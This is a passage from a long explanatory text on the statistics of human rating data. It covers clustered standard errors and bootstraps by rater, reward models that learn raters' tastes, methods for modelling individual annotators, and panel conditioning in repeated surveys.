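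A simulation in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) shows how easily this can go unnoticed. The data had 100 clusters of about 1,000 observations each, and a treatment had a positive effect in half the clusters and an equally large negative effect in the rest. In rating data, the clusters would be raters and the effect would be a preference for model A over model B. The correlation of residuals within clusters was only 0.001, so a check for general leniency would find nothing. But the standard error of the effect was 0.004 without adjusting for clustering and 0.100 with the adjustment. Allowing each cluster its own average level didn't remove the gap.

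With few raters, a mixed model cannot estimate the rater variance well. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* uses three AI models as raters and estimates the variance in their severity at 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The estimated rater variance can even be zero, in which case the mixed model does not correct for raters at all.

### Bootstraps that resample whole raters

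A bootstrap creates thousands of artificial datasets from the real one and measures how much the result varies between them. To allow for dependence, the analyst draws raters rather than individual judgments. If the study has R raters, each artificial dataset is built from R random draws, with repeats allowed, and includes all of a rater's judgments each time that rater is drawn. The middle 95% of the results forms the 95% confidence interval.

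This works for almost any statistic, including ones with no convenient formula, such as an Elo score. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of collecting quality judgments, used it to estimate how often raters preferred the better of two outputs. The estimate was 66.9% of comparisons, with an interval from 62.2% to 71.5%.

The bootstrap assumes that raters are independent of one another and typical of raters outside the study. With three raters, resampling can produce only ten different combinations, and one draw in nine consists of the same person three times. It also underestimates the variance of a simple average by a third when the three have equal workloads. One very prolific rater causes a different problem, because the size of each resampled dataset then depends heavily on how often that person is drawn.

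For linear regressions, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap. The analyst keeps every rater and their workload, assumes there is no effect, and creates artificial data by randomly keeping or flipping the signs of each rater's residuals as a group. This method is often more reliable, but with three raters, only eight patterns of signs are possible.

The pigeonhole bootstrap resamples raters and items separately. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains that the counts multiply, so if a rater is drawn twice and an item three times, that rater's judgment of that item appears six times. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites a proof that no bootstrap can be exact for data like these. The pigeonhole version usually overstates the variance slightly, which is safer than understating it. According to *The pigeonhole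 bootstrap* (2007), it remains reasonable when the data are very uneven, and the analyst doesn't have to fit a mixed model first.

### How much difference it makes to track raters

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used bootstraps to test what happens when an analysis ignores who made each judgment. They worked with three public datasets:

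- DICES has 350 conversations, and all 123 raters judged the safety of every one.
- The Stanford toxicity dataset has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters. The same raters judged a whole batch of 20 comments.
- D3code has 4,554 items that 4,309 people in 21 countries judged for offensiveness.

They resampled the data in three ways. Crossed resampling draws items and raters separately, so each rater's judgments stay together across items. Per-item resampling draws a new set of raters for each item, so it doesn't preserve the link between one rater's judgments on different items. Batch resampling draws whole batches first, then items and raters within each batch.

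Pandita and colleagues then simulated a comparison between two models that predict human labels. Model A's labels came from resampled human raters, so it was as good as a model could be. Model B's labels were produced the same way, but a fraction of them were then changed at random, so a good test should find that A is better. They tried nine budgets from 100 to 50,000 judgments, between 1 and 100 raters per item, four noise levels from 10% to 40%, and eight performance measures, repeating the sampling 1,000 times.

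On DICES, with 30% noise and 5,000 judgments, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 with per-item resampling and 0.045 with crossed resampling. Accuracy here is how often a model's most common label for an item matches that of a reference group of raters. Both p-values fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, so at this budget the verdict would be the same. It changes when the models are closer together, as the smallest budgets that reached p < 0.05 show:

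| Dataset | Share of model B's labels changed | Budget if raters are not tracked | Budget if raters or batches are tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 30% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DICES | 20% | 25,000 | More than 50,000 |
| Toxicity | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity | 20% | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The toxicity figures compare per-item with batch resampling. Some of the fivefold increase may come from similarities between the comments in a batch, because batch resampling also keeps those comments together. D3code reports only per-item resampling, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

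Tracking which rater gave each label often raised the best number of raters per item. For the mean absolute error, which compares the full spread of labels on each item, the best number rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. Under crossed resampling, the same people judge every item, so 5,000 judgments can mean five people judging 1,000 items or 40 people judging 125. Errors from individual taste shrink only with more people. Measures that use the spread of labels also need many labels per item, even when the judgments are independent.

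This isn't a universal rule, because one rater per item was best for accuracy on the toxicity data whether or not the analysis tracked batches. The DICES result also doesn't show that each item needs 40 labels. In fully crossed data, every rater labels every item, so the number of raters per item equals the total number of raters, and it is impossible to tell which matters. A developer could instead hire many people and give them different items.

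The budgets are not a guide to planning a real comparison of chatbots, because model B differs from model A only by random errors, which no rater has reason to like or dislike. Real models differ in length, tone and style, and each rater brings the same tastes to every item. The simulation leaves out this source of dependence, so it probably understates how much using few raters reduces reliability. Pandita and colleagues also acknowledge that drawing large samples from a limited set of raters is a poor substitute for collecting more judgments.

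### Small preferences and the independence check

Real differences between models can be small. Lee's figure of 731 judgments for a 56% win rate comes from a general rule. If the better model wins a share 0.5 + δ of the time, the same 90% chance of detecting the difference, at the 5% significance level, takes about

n = 2.63 / δ²

independent judgments. Halving the margin δ quadruples the number. A model that wins 55% of comparisons needs about 1,050.

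Lee applied the rule to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from anonymous models. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, six had a margin of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which requires about 506 votes. MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of questions, had three such pairs out of 15. Their median margin was 0.037, which requires about 1,878 votes. Lee concludes that many inconclusive comparisons had too little data and don't show that the models are equally good.

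Lee clustered the Arena votes by prompt to check whether dependence affected the results, but more than 99.9% of the clusters contained a single vote. Lee takes the median ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors, 1.000, as evidence that correlation is negligible, but with so many single-vote clusters the ratio had to be almost exactly 1 whether or not votes were correlated. The check also doesn't group votes by voter, so it can't show whether some visitors voted many times with the same tastes.

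Lee also calculates the effect of a hypothetical correlation between votes, but treats all the votes as one cluster, as if one person had cast them. Under that assumption, a correlation of 0.001 makes it impossible to detect a 55% win rate with any number of votes. If 100 voters each cast the same number of votes, the same correlation would raise the number of votes required from 1,051 to about 1,061. The number required for Arena depends on how many people voted and how unevenly the votes were spread among them, which can't be determined without voter identifiers.

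### When clustering changes the conclusion

Accounting for repeated raters sometimes doesn't change the result. In *JudgmentBench*, the interval stays well above 50%, and leaving out any one rater keeps the estimate between 66.1% and 67.5%. Clustering also tends to matter little when each person gives only a few judgments, or when the difference between models is large.

But in large datasets, clustering can change the results drastically. MacKinnon and colleagues studied the link between the minimum wage and teenage employment in the United States, using 1.5 million survey responses. With no clustering, the p-value was below one in a million. It rose to 0.008 when they clustered by state and year together, but to 0.18 by state and 0.34 by region, which left little evidence of an effect on employment. The link with school enrolment, which they tested on the same responses, stayed significant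 at the 5% level however they clustered, so an analyst can't tell in advance which results will remain significant.

The example also shows the danger of choosing clusters that are too small. In rater data, clustering by working session is like clustering by state and year. It ignores that the same person returns the next day with the same tastes. Clustering by vendor would allow for shared training, but a study with only two or three vendors has too few clusters for a reliable answer.

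Abadie and colleagues raise a different objection, that clustering can make intervals too wide. In their simulation with 100 clusters, the smaller, unclustered standard error was correct, because the clusters were the whole population and the researchers had sampled and treated individuals at random. The same would hold for the hospital that wants to suit only its own nurses, if all of them took part. A company that sells to the public should cluster by rater even if a quick check finds little correlation.

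### What a dataset has to record

Each of these corrections requires the original judgments and rater identifiers. The identifiers can be random numbers, with the key to people's names stored separately, but they must stay the same across sessions, rounds and studies. If a returning rater gets a new number each month, the analysis will count one person as several. Pandita and colleagues found few datasets they could use, because public benchmarks often leave out rater identifiers.

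The analyst also needs to know which item and models each judgment concerns, and the order in which the rater made the judgments. Clustering by rater gives a valid standard error even if raters change over time, provided there are enough of them, but it doesn't reveal that they changed. The order shows how much practice a rater had before each judgment. Timestamps also show breaks between sessions and let the analyst match a shift in judgments to a new model version or new instructions.

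MacKinnon and colleagues recommend reporting the number of clusters, and their median and maximum size, with any clustered results. For rater data, this means the number of raters and the median and maximum number of judgments per rater. Nobody can recover these figures if the developer saves only the majority verdict on each item.

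## Models that learn the rater instead of the task

When the same raters supply both training and test data, a model's test score includes what it has learned about their habits. A confidence interval clustered by rater can then have the right width but be centred on the wrong number.

Suppose 20 raters pick the longer of two answers 70% of the time, while the general public does so 55% of the time. A reward model that always favoured the longer answer would correctly predict 70% of the raters' choices in new comparisons, but only 55% of the public's.

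Developers usually set aside some of the items as a test set, which leaves many of the same raters in both the training and test sets. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) split five datasets of ratings this way in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. The overlap between training and test raters was 85% to 92% in four of the datasets and 40% in the fifth. A rater-disjoint split instead puts all of a rater's judgments in either the training set or the test set.

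### Evidence from questions that crowdworkers wrote

In language research, the case for separating raters goes back to *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), which studied three datasets whose items were written by crowdworkers. For MNLI, a worker read one sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA, workers turned scientific facts into multiple-choice questions, including the wrong answers. For CommonsenseQA, they wrote questions that linked two everyday concepts. The researchers trained BERT, then one of the strongest language models for such tasks, on each dataset.

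In the first experiment, the worker's identifier was added to every item. This would help only if workers had habits linked to the correct answers. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

BERT could also often identify who had written an item from the text alone. The researchers trained it to label each item with one of the dataset's five most productive workers or "other". Its F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.76 to 0.91 for the top five in CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA worker, who wrote 24% of that dataset. The MNLI scores were all below 0.5. This suggests that MNLI workers' identities help a model that is given them but are hard to infer from the text.

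In the third experiment, Geva and colleagues tested BERT on items written by workers who were absent from its training data. For each dataset, they held out five different groups of five workers, all of whom had written few items, and compared BERT's accuracy on those workers' items with its accuracy on a random split of the same size.

| Dataset | Items | Workers | Accuracy without and with the identifier | Change in accuracy on unseen workers, lowest and highest of five groups |
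|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2%, 56.4% | −23.3 and −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6%, 55.3% | −9.5 and +6.5 points |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9%, 84.5% | −4.6 and +2.5 points |

OpenBookQA accuracy fell for all five groups, by 17 points on average. On the other two datasets it rose for some groups and fell for others, with an average fall of about one point. The smallest test sets for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA had only about 44 questions, so the result for any one group is unreliable. Still, large falls in all five OpenBookQA groups are hard to explain by chance.

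Accuracy can also change because the unseen workers wrote harder or easier questions. When Geva and colleagues held out one prolific OpenBookQA worker at a time, the change ranged from a fall of 13.5 points to a rise of 8.2. To separate habits from difficulty, they moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the held-out worker's items into the training data, in place of the same number of others. If the questions were just hard, training on some of them should make little difference. But accuracy rose rapidly, by 10 to 20 points, for the prolific workers in both question-answering datasets, while MNLI barely changed. Some of that gain may come from workers returning to the same subjects rather than from their writing style. With an ordinary random split, either kind of gain would have been mistaken for skill at the task.

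The researchers suggest that MNLI fared better because it is much larger and its workers shared the writing more evenly. They recommend testing models on examples from new workers during data collection, and having different workers write the training and test sets.

### Habits that come from the instructions

A rater-disjoint split can detect habits that differ between people, but not habits that everyone picks up from the same instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) looked for these shared habits in 14 language benchmarks. Instructions for crowdworkers usually include a few sample items. On average, 73% of a benchmark's sample items followed one dominant wording pattern, as did about 61% of the items workers then wrote. In Quoref, a reading test, about 36% of the sample questions began "What is the name", and so did about 59% of the questions workers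 wrote.

The pattern might simply reflect the task, since people naturally ask for names in some kinds of test. To check, Parmar and colleagues compared items from workers who had and hadn't seen sample items, for Quoref and one other benchmark. The dominant pattern was much less common in items from workers who hadn't seen samples.

Instruction bias can inflate test scores. On seven benchmarks, Parmar and colleagues' smaller models had an average F1 score of 56.4 out of 100 on items with the pattern from the instructions and 52.4 on the others. The gap was only 1.4 points for larger models. Across the 14 benchmarks, the pattern was about equally common in training data (59%) and test data (62%). Giving the test set to different workers would still leave the pattern in both sets, because those workers would have read the same samples.

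A developer can detect this bias by scoring the model separately on test items with and without the pattern, or by collecting a second test set with different instructions. Parmar and colleagues suggest preventing it by showing each worker a different random selection of examples from a growing pool.

### What can leak when raters only choose

People who write questions leave traces of their style in them. In a preference comparison, a model writes both answers and the rater only picks one. If someone other than the rater wrote the prompt, nothing in the text identifies the rater, so a reward model can't use the text to match its predictions to that rater's preferences. It can still learn the average preferences of the pool, weighted towards the raters who made the most comparisons. It would learn the preference for long answers in the earlier example this way.

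Some preference data contains both kinds of leak. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers wrote their own side of each conversation before choosing between replies, so a reward model could in principle learn that people who phrase requests in a certain way like short answers. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) split these prompts by customer in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, so no customer's prompts appeared in both training and test data. This prevents a model from exploiting a customer's writing habits, but it doesn't prevent the model from exploiting a labeller's taste.

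The rater preferences that a reward model can pick up are often about style. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found clear disagreement between raters on 39% of the answer pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, one of NVIDIA's datasets. They read samples of these pairs to find the causes. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, and formatting in 20% and 32%. A reward model can easily detect length and formatting, so it can easily learn a rater pool's preferences about them.

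Standard reward models also don't show when the choice between answers is a matter of taste. Zhang and colleagues tested such models on 500 held-out items from each dataset and found that they favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

### Testing reward models on new raters

Ouyang and colleagues ran an early test of this for InstructGPT. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been tested. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers in the training set and 69.6% of the choices of unseen labellers. Guessing would get 50%, so the models lost about an eighth of their advantage over guessing on unseen labellers.

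The loss might be larger for raters outside OpenAI's pool. OpenAI chose its labellers with a screening test, trained them for the project and answered their questions in a shared chat room, which tends to make an unseen labeller from that pool easier to predict.

OpenAI checked its main evaluations with a separate group of labellers, who came from the same vendors but didn't take the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers, which is good evidence that the improvement didn't just reflect the original labellers' taste. But the difference between the two models was very large, with the original labellers preferring the biggest InstructGPT model 85% of the time. Differences in taste between rater pools matter more when two models are close.

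Few studies published in 2025 or 2026 appear to test reward models on raters who were not in the training data. Raj does, using PRISM. A reward model trained on 21,474 comparisons from 1,113 people correctly predicted 64.0% of 5,402 comparisons from 278 other people. The paper also reports an accuracy of 68.3%, but on a different set of comparisons, so the difference doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost on new people.

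A developer can measure how much accuracy a model loses on new raters' judgments if several raters have judged each item. Suppose every rater has judged every item, and the developer holds out 20% of the raters and 20% of the items. The model trains on the other raters' judgments of the other items (64% of the data). Two test sets cover the held-out items, one with judgments from the training raters (16%) and one with judgments from the held-out raters (4%). The held-out raters' judgments of the training items (the remaining 16%) are not used. Because both test sets contain the same items, a difference in accuracy between them can't come from one set having harder items.

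Some raters are also less consistent, which makes them harder to predict. The developer should therefore repeat the test with different groups of held-out raters and cluster the results by rater.

### Giving the model the rater's identity

Some researchers deliberately give a model the rater's identity to preserve disagreement instead of averaging it away. These models predict how a particular person would judge a new item, whereas analysts use mixed models mainly to get an accurate standard error.

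Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a model with a separate output for each rater. A shared BERT model turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small final layer for each rater converts those numbers into that rater's predicted label. Every judgment helps to train the shared part, but only a rater's own judgments train that rater's layer. The system takes a majority vote of the predicted labels to get a single verdict.

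The test used the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 raters labelled 27,665 social media posts as hate speech or not. The model predicted the raters' majority verdict with an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority verdicts. It was also better at identifying posts the raters disagreed about. Completely separate models for each rater scored only 53.5, because some raters had supplied too little data.

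Sparse data also limited the shared version. On a dataset of emotion labels from 82 raters, it beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. Some raters' layers had no positive examples of an emotion to train on. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, the shared version beat the ordinary model on four of the six, mostly by small margins. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports better results from grouping raters who tend to agree and training for each group instead of each person, which also takes less computation.

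A second method represents each rater as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model adjusts during training to capture how that person judges. *Jury Learning* (2022) takes this approach from film recommendation systems. It combines an embedding of the text with embeddings of the rater and of the groups the rater belongs to, such as gender or political affiliation, to predict the score that person would give.

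The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six conservatives and six liberals. The system draws many juries with that makeup from the raters in the dataset, averages the predicted scores within each jury, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. The developer can change whose views count without collecting new labels.

On the Stanford toxicity dataset, where raters scored comments from 0 to 4, a standard model's predictions of individual scores were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding the individual raters' identities as well reduced it to 0.61. Raters had typically labelled only about 20 comments each, so even a short record can reveal a lot about someone's standards. When 16 online moderators designed their own juries, the juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard model's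 decisions.

### New people and people who change

Including a rater's identity in a model's input helps predict their ratings, but most of this gain disappears with new raters. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3, an open language model, to predict 147,297 ratings that 2,614 people gave for five qualities, including politeness and offensiveness. They added the kind of scoring layer that reward models use and gave the model either the text alone or the text with the rater's identifier, demographic details or both.

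When the same raters appeared in training and test data, the rater identifier greatly improved predictions on all five tasks. Demographic details helped less, and adding them to the identifier made no substantial difference. When the test raters were absent from the training data, both kinds of information improved predictions at most negligibly over the text alone. An unfamiliar identifier could hardly have helped, but demographic details might have if the model had learned how people of a certain age or education tend to judge.

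Orlikowski and colleagues found that the model mostly used demographic details to identify individual raters. The details helped a lot for raters with a unique combination of age, gender, race and education, but not consistently for raters who shared their profile with many others. Results elsewhere are mixed. The paper cites a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic details improved predictions, while rater identifiers made them worse than using the text alone.

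A model that relies on rater embeddings has no information about a new rater's habits. Xu and colleagues give all new raters the same default embedding, which starts as random numbers. Their model can still use demographic details, but it treats new raters with the same details identically. Raj's method, which corrects for how each person uses a rating scale, applies the average correction to anyone who has given no ratings. It does worse than the average correction when a person has given around three ratings, and better from five onwards. A developer can therefore adapt a model to new raters by asking them for a few judgments, but can't adapt it to members of the public who have never rated anything.

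Jury learning has the same limit, since only people in the dataset can serve on a jury. The test data for *Jury Learning* included 11,262 raters, but only 54 were Hispanic conservative men. A developer can give those men more votes, but their views may differ from those of Hispanic conservative men who don't do crowdwork. The interface does not form a jury if a group has too few members.

These models also assume that each rater's habits stay the same. If someone judges strictly in March and leniently in June, a single embedding will fall somewhere in between and fit neither month well. Raj tested this assumption by fitting the corrections to earlier PRISM ratings and applying them to later ones. The corrections reduced prediction error by 7.6%, compared with 8.6% when the split ignored time, so people's habits were fairly stable over the study. But nobody in that analysis gave more than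 144 ratings, whereas prolific members of Anthropic's red team made an average of 620 attacks each.

A model could use a separate embedding for each rater in each month. This would track changes in the rater's judgments, but it would not show whether the rater or the answers being rated had changed, unless the rater also judged some of the same items again.

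## Panel conditioning: how being surveyed changes later answers

Many large surveys rely on a panel, a group of people who answer questions repeatedly over months or years. Each round of questions is called a wave. Panel conditioning is the difference between the answers experienced members give and the answers they would have given at the same time if they had never taken part before. Social scientists have worried about it since at least 1940.

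### Changes in people and changes in reporting

Taking part in a survey can change what people know, think or do. The main explanation is the cognitive stimulus hypothesis, which *Can I Use a Panel?* (Das, Toepoel and van Soest, 2007) describes in its review of earlier work. Under this hypothesis, a question makes people think about a subject after the interview, discuss it with friends or look it up, so they come to the next interview with more knowledge or firmer opinions.

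Being surveyed can also change people's behaviour. *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 study by Bach and Eckman of a survey about employment. Unemployed panel members increasingly reported joining government job programmes, and administrative records confirmed that they had joined.

Being surveyed may also change what people report without changing the people themselves. Halpern-Manners (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, gives several ways this could happen. Someone who said they had a job and then faced a long series of questions about it may claim to be out of work next time. People who have learned how the interview works may understand the questions better and answer more accurately. People who have come to trust the interviewer may reveal more.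 Someone who was embarrassed to admit to something may hide it next time, or may actually stop doing it.

Some of these changes make the data worse and others make it better. If respondents answer more frankly in the second wave of a survey because they took part in the first, that is still panel conditioning, and an analyst who compares the two waves will mistake the added frankness for a change in society.

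### Why comparing old and new members misleads

Comparing long-standing panel members with new ones does not by itself show the effect of being surveyed, because members who stay for years differ from those who leave. If people who enjoy politics are more likely to stay, the experienced members will be more political than the newcomers even if the interviews changed nobody. Recruitment methods also change over time. The German Internet Panel, for example, recruited members through face-to-face interviews in 2012 and 2014 but only by post in 2018, and the two methods may attract different people.

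Comparing members' answers with their own earlier answers avoids both problems, but the world may have changed between the two interviews.

*The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* describes an Austrian election survey with up to 23 waves and no independent samples for comparison, so its researchers checked for conditioning by relating the quality of people's answers to the number of waves they had completed. This is better than no check, but people who complete 23 waves may have been unusually conscientious from the start. The same problem arises when a developer compares its most prolific raters with its occasional ones.

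### Comparing a panel with a fresh sample

Das and colleagues used fresh samples to work out how much of the difference could come from attrition. In February 2004, 7.6% of the members of a Dutch online panel had heard of Stichting Pensioenkijker, a foundation that informs the public about pensions. A year later, 16.5% of the members who were still taking part had heard of it. But so had 11.3% of a fresh sample who had never answered the question. The foundation had become better known among the public by about 3.7 percentage points, and another 5.2 points came from something about the panel. Das and colleagues call this remainder the total bias:

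total bias = conditioning effect + attrition bias.

Between the two waves, 10.7% of the original members left. If none of them would have heard of the foundation, then the 11.3% of original members who would have heard of it without an earlier interview were all among the 89.3% who stayed, and made up 12.6% of that group (11.3/89.3). In fact, 16.5% of those who stayed had heard of it. So even if attrition distorted the panel as much as possible, conditioning added at least 3.9 points, and this minimum was statistically significant.

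The method is less conclusive when more people leave. For a question about campylobacter, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, 28.1% of the remaining members said they knew what it was, compared with 21.9% of a fresh sample. But 18.8% of the members had left during the two years, and the minimum conditioning effect was only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. Under moderate assumptions, for example that attrition distorted the answers equally in both waves, Das and colleagues found that nearly all of the 6.2-point gap was conditioning.

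They found a significant effect for three of four knowledge questions. The exception was a question about salmonella, which about 97% of people could already answer. None of their ten questions about facts, behaviour, attitudes or expectations showed a significant bias, but the samples were too small to rule out moderate effects. Predictions of when Turkey would join the European Union shifted by 4.4 points, which was not much less than the effect for the pension foundation and narrowly missed significance.

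### Comparing cohorts that overlap

A fresh sample includes people who would soon drop out of a panel, while the panel has already lost such people. Researchers can fix this mismatch by interviewing the fresh sample again later and comparing the panel only with those who came back.

Halpern-Manners did this with the General Social Survey, one of the most widely used surveys of American society. Since 2006, it has interviewed each group of recruits up to three times, two years apart, with a new group starting every two years. The analysis compared answers to the same questions in 2008, when 1,536 people who had joined in 2006 gave their second interview and 1,581 new recruits gave their first. All 1,581 gave a second interview in 2010, so both groups consisted of people willing to be interviewed at least twice.

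Of 297 questions, 35 had answers that differed between the groups at the 5% significance level, when chance alone would produce about 15. Ten remained significant after a correction that limits the share of false alarms among the accepted results. These are some of the larger differences, with the last column showing whether each survived that correction at the looser 10% level:

| Answer in 2008 | Second interview | First interview | Survives correction |
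|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to give information about their phone | 1.2% | 7.9% | Yes |
| Refused to report their income | 4.3% | 6.1% | Yes |
| Said public assistance for Black Americans was about right | 53.5% | 43.6% | Yes |
| Said people have a right to make hateful speeches in public | 67.1% | 60.8% | Yes |
| Correctly answered a question about antibiotics | 65.6% | 59.4% | No |
| Correctly answered a question about electrons and atoms | 75.8% | 70.5% | No |

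The lower refusal rates fit the idea that people come to trust the survey. The science results are not individually significant after correction, but people in their second interview did better on four science questions, which fits the Dutch findings.

The comparison assumes that the same kinds of people dropped out of both cohorts, and Halpern-Manners found no significant evidence against this. The two groups also gave similar answers to 19 questions that were new in 2008, which neither had practised. Only one differed at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. A few results are still puzzling. For example, a larger share of people in their second interview said they were divorced or widowed (25.9% against 21.6%), though an interview can hardly have changed their marital status. Halpern-Manners suggests that they had become more willing to say so, but the groups may not have been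 perfectly matched.

### Randomly assigning people to more surveys

Random assignment is the cleanest design, because the groups differ only by chance at the start. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) describes an experiment on its own panel of more than 13,000 Americans. In November 2019, Pew surveyed panel members about news and the media. It then randomly chose 1,000 of them to get no more questions on these subjects for 11 months, and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys about them. In August 2020, both groups and a set of new recruits answered some of the original questions.

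Among people who had kept answering, 50% said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 57% of those who had been given a break. If surveys stimulated interest in politics, the people who kept answering should have had the higher figure. Reports of discussing politics also fell, but apparently straight after joining. The figure was 24% for new recruits, 18% for members given the long break, and nearly the same for members who had kept answering. The comparison with new recruits is less secure, because Pew didn't assign them at random and had to use statistical weights to make them comparable.

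Pew's preferred explanation is that people exaggerate their good habits to strangers and become more honest as they grow to trust the survey, but it acknowledges that tired or hurried respondents could produce the same pattern. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because nobody has a record of how closely these people actually followed what was happening in government.

Pew also compared groups that had joined in different years and found one apparent change in behaviour. In October 2018, 76% of that year's recruits said they were registered to vote, compared with 79% of those who had joined in 2015 or 2017 and 82% of those who had joined in 2014. New recruits had the lowest rate every time Pew checked, which suggests that joining the panel reminds people to register. Pew also checked actual voting, using turnout records from before and after people joined. In 2014, existing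 members voted at a slightly higher rate (68%) than those who would join later (62% to 64%), but that gap had disappeared by the next election.

Cornesse and colleagues tested a much more sudden increase in surveys. The German Internet Panel normally questions its members every two months. In the spring of 2020, researchers randomly assigned 5,598 members to an extra survey about the COVID-19 pandemic every week for 16 weeks, while 799 carried on as usual. Over the next year and a half, the researchers compared the two groups' answers to the regular surveys in 112 tests:

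| Subject of the question | Tests | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly about COVID-19 | 22 | 8 | 4 |
| Also in the weekly surveys, but not explicitly about COVID-19 | 29 | 6 | 1 |
| Unrelated | 61 | 7 | 0 |

The effects were mostly on answers about the pandemic, the subject of the extra surveys, and they went in different directions. People who had answered weekly felt less personally threatened by the virus, by 0.8 points on an 11-point scale, and thought they were less likely to catch it, but they were more concerned about the pandemic in general. The panel asked three times whether the benefits of the restrictions justified the economic damage, and the groups differed by about the same amount each time, so this effect didn't fade quickly.

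Cornesse and colleagues conclude that most of the 21 initial differences were probably flukes, since only five survived the correction. That conclusion seems too strong. Chance alone would produce only about six significant results in 112 tests, and the correction they used is strict enough to remove real effects along with false ones. The experiment may also have missed effects that set in early, because even the newest members had been invited to ten regular surveys before it started.

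Neither of these experiments separates familiarity with a particular question from general practice at answering surveys. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, designed an experiment that could. They surveyed members of a commercial German panel in six waves. One group answered the same questions every time, while the other answered questions on different subjects and saw the repeated ones only in the last wave.

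The researchers measured "satisficing", the mental shortcuts people take to save effort, by randomly varying how a question was presented. In the first wave, 78% of people said that the state should be responsible for providing adequate housing when that option came first, but 50% did when it came last. Over the next five waves, the gap was between 14 and 21 points. The researchers found no consistent increase or decrease in this order effect, in people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they were shown, or in their use of "don't know". The main analysis covered the 552 people who completed all six monthly waves, who may have been more patient than those who left.

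### Why researchers disagree about its importance

Organisations that run large panels mostly conclude that conditioning is a small problem. *Panel Conditioning* (Bilgen and Dutwin, 2023) reports on AmeriSpeak, an American panel run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. NORC asked newer and longer-standing members about politics, including factual questions such as which party controlled the Senate, and adjusted for demographic differences linked to attrition. It found that time on the panel had no significant effect on answers to the factual questions. When NORC repeated the survey almost a year later, members were about as likely as before to answer "don't know" or to give the same answer to a whole series of questions, and their opinions were about as extreme. Bilgen and Dutwin still advise caution about repeating knowledge questions, because other studies have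 found that conditioning affects the answers.

Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012), in an earlier paper also called *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, argue that social scientists should worry more about panel conditioning. The studies' findings are more alike than their conclusions. Most questions in the General Social Survey showed no detectable effect, and one answer moved by 7 points in Pew's panel, which Pew considers healthy. Pew was looking mainly for harmful changes and classed this one as a probable improvement, but it would still mislead an analyst who wanted to know whether Americans were losing interest in politics.

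Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff (2020), in *Conditioning Effects in Panel Studies*, combined 154 comparisons from 19 reports on sensitive subjects such as drug use. On average, experienced respondents did not give significantly more or less socially acceptable answers than new respondents. But a few studies found medium or large effects in opposite directions. Cornesse and colleagues describe two such experiments. In one, asking people about drunk driving and minor theft made them more likely to report them later, while in the other, asking about smoking, drinking and drugs made people less likely to report using them.

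Burgard and colleagues found that conditioning effects were weaker when more time passed between waves, but not stronger when people had done more interviews. This is weak evidence about heavy repetition, because in about half of the comparisons the experienced group had done only one earlier interview.

### Which answers change

Knowledge questions give the most consistent evidence of an effect, although NORC didn't find one. A person can look up a fact after one interview and remember it at the next. Opinions on the subject of a repeated survey can also change, as the COVID-19 experiment shows. Long-held identities seem much more stable. In 20 comparisons of party identification between panel members who had joined at different times, Pew found no significant differences.

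In *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions*, Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel (2013) found that new respondents said "don't know" significantly more often than trained ones, but that training had no systematic effect on the opinions of those who answered.

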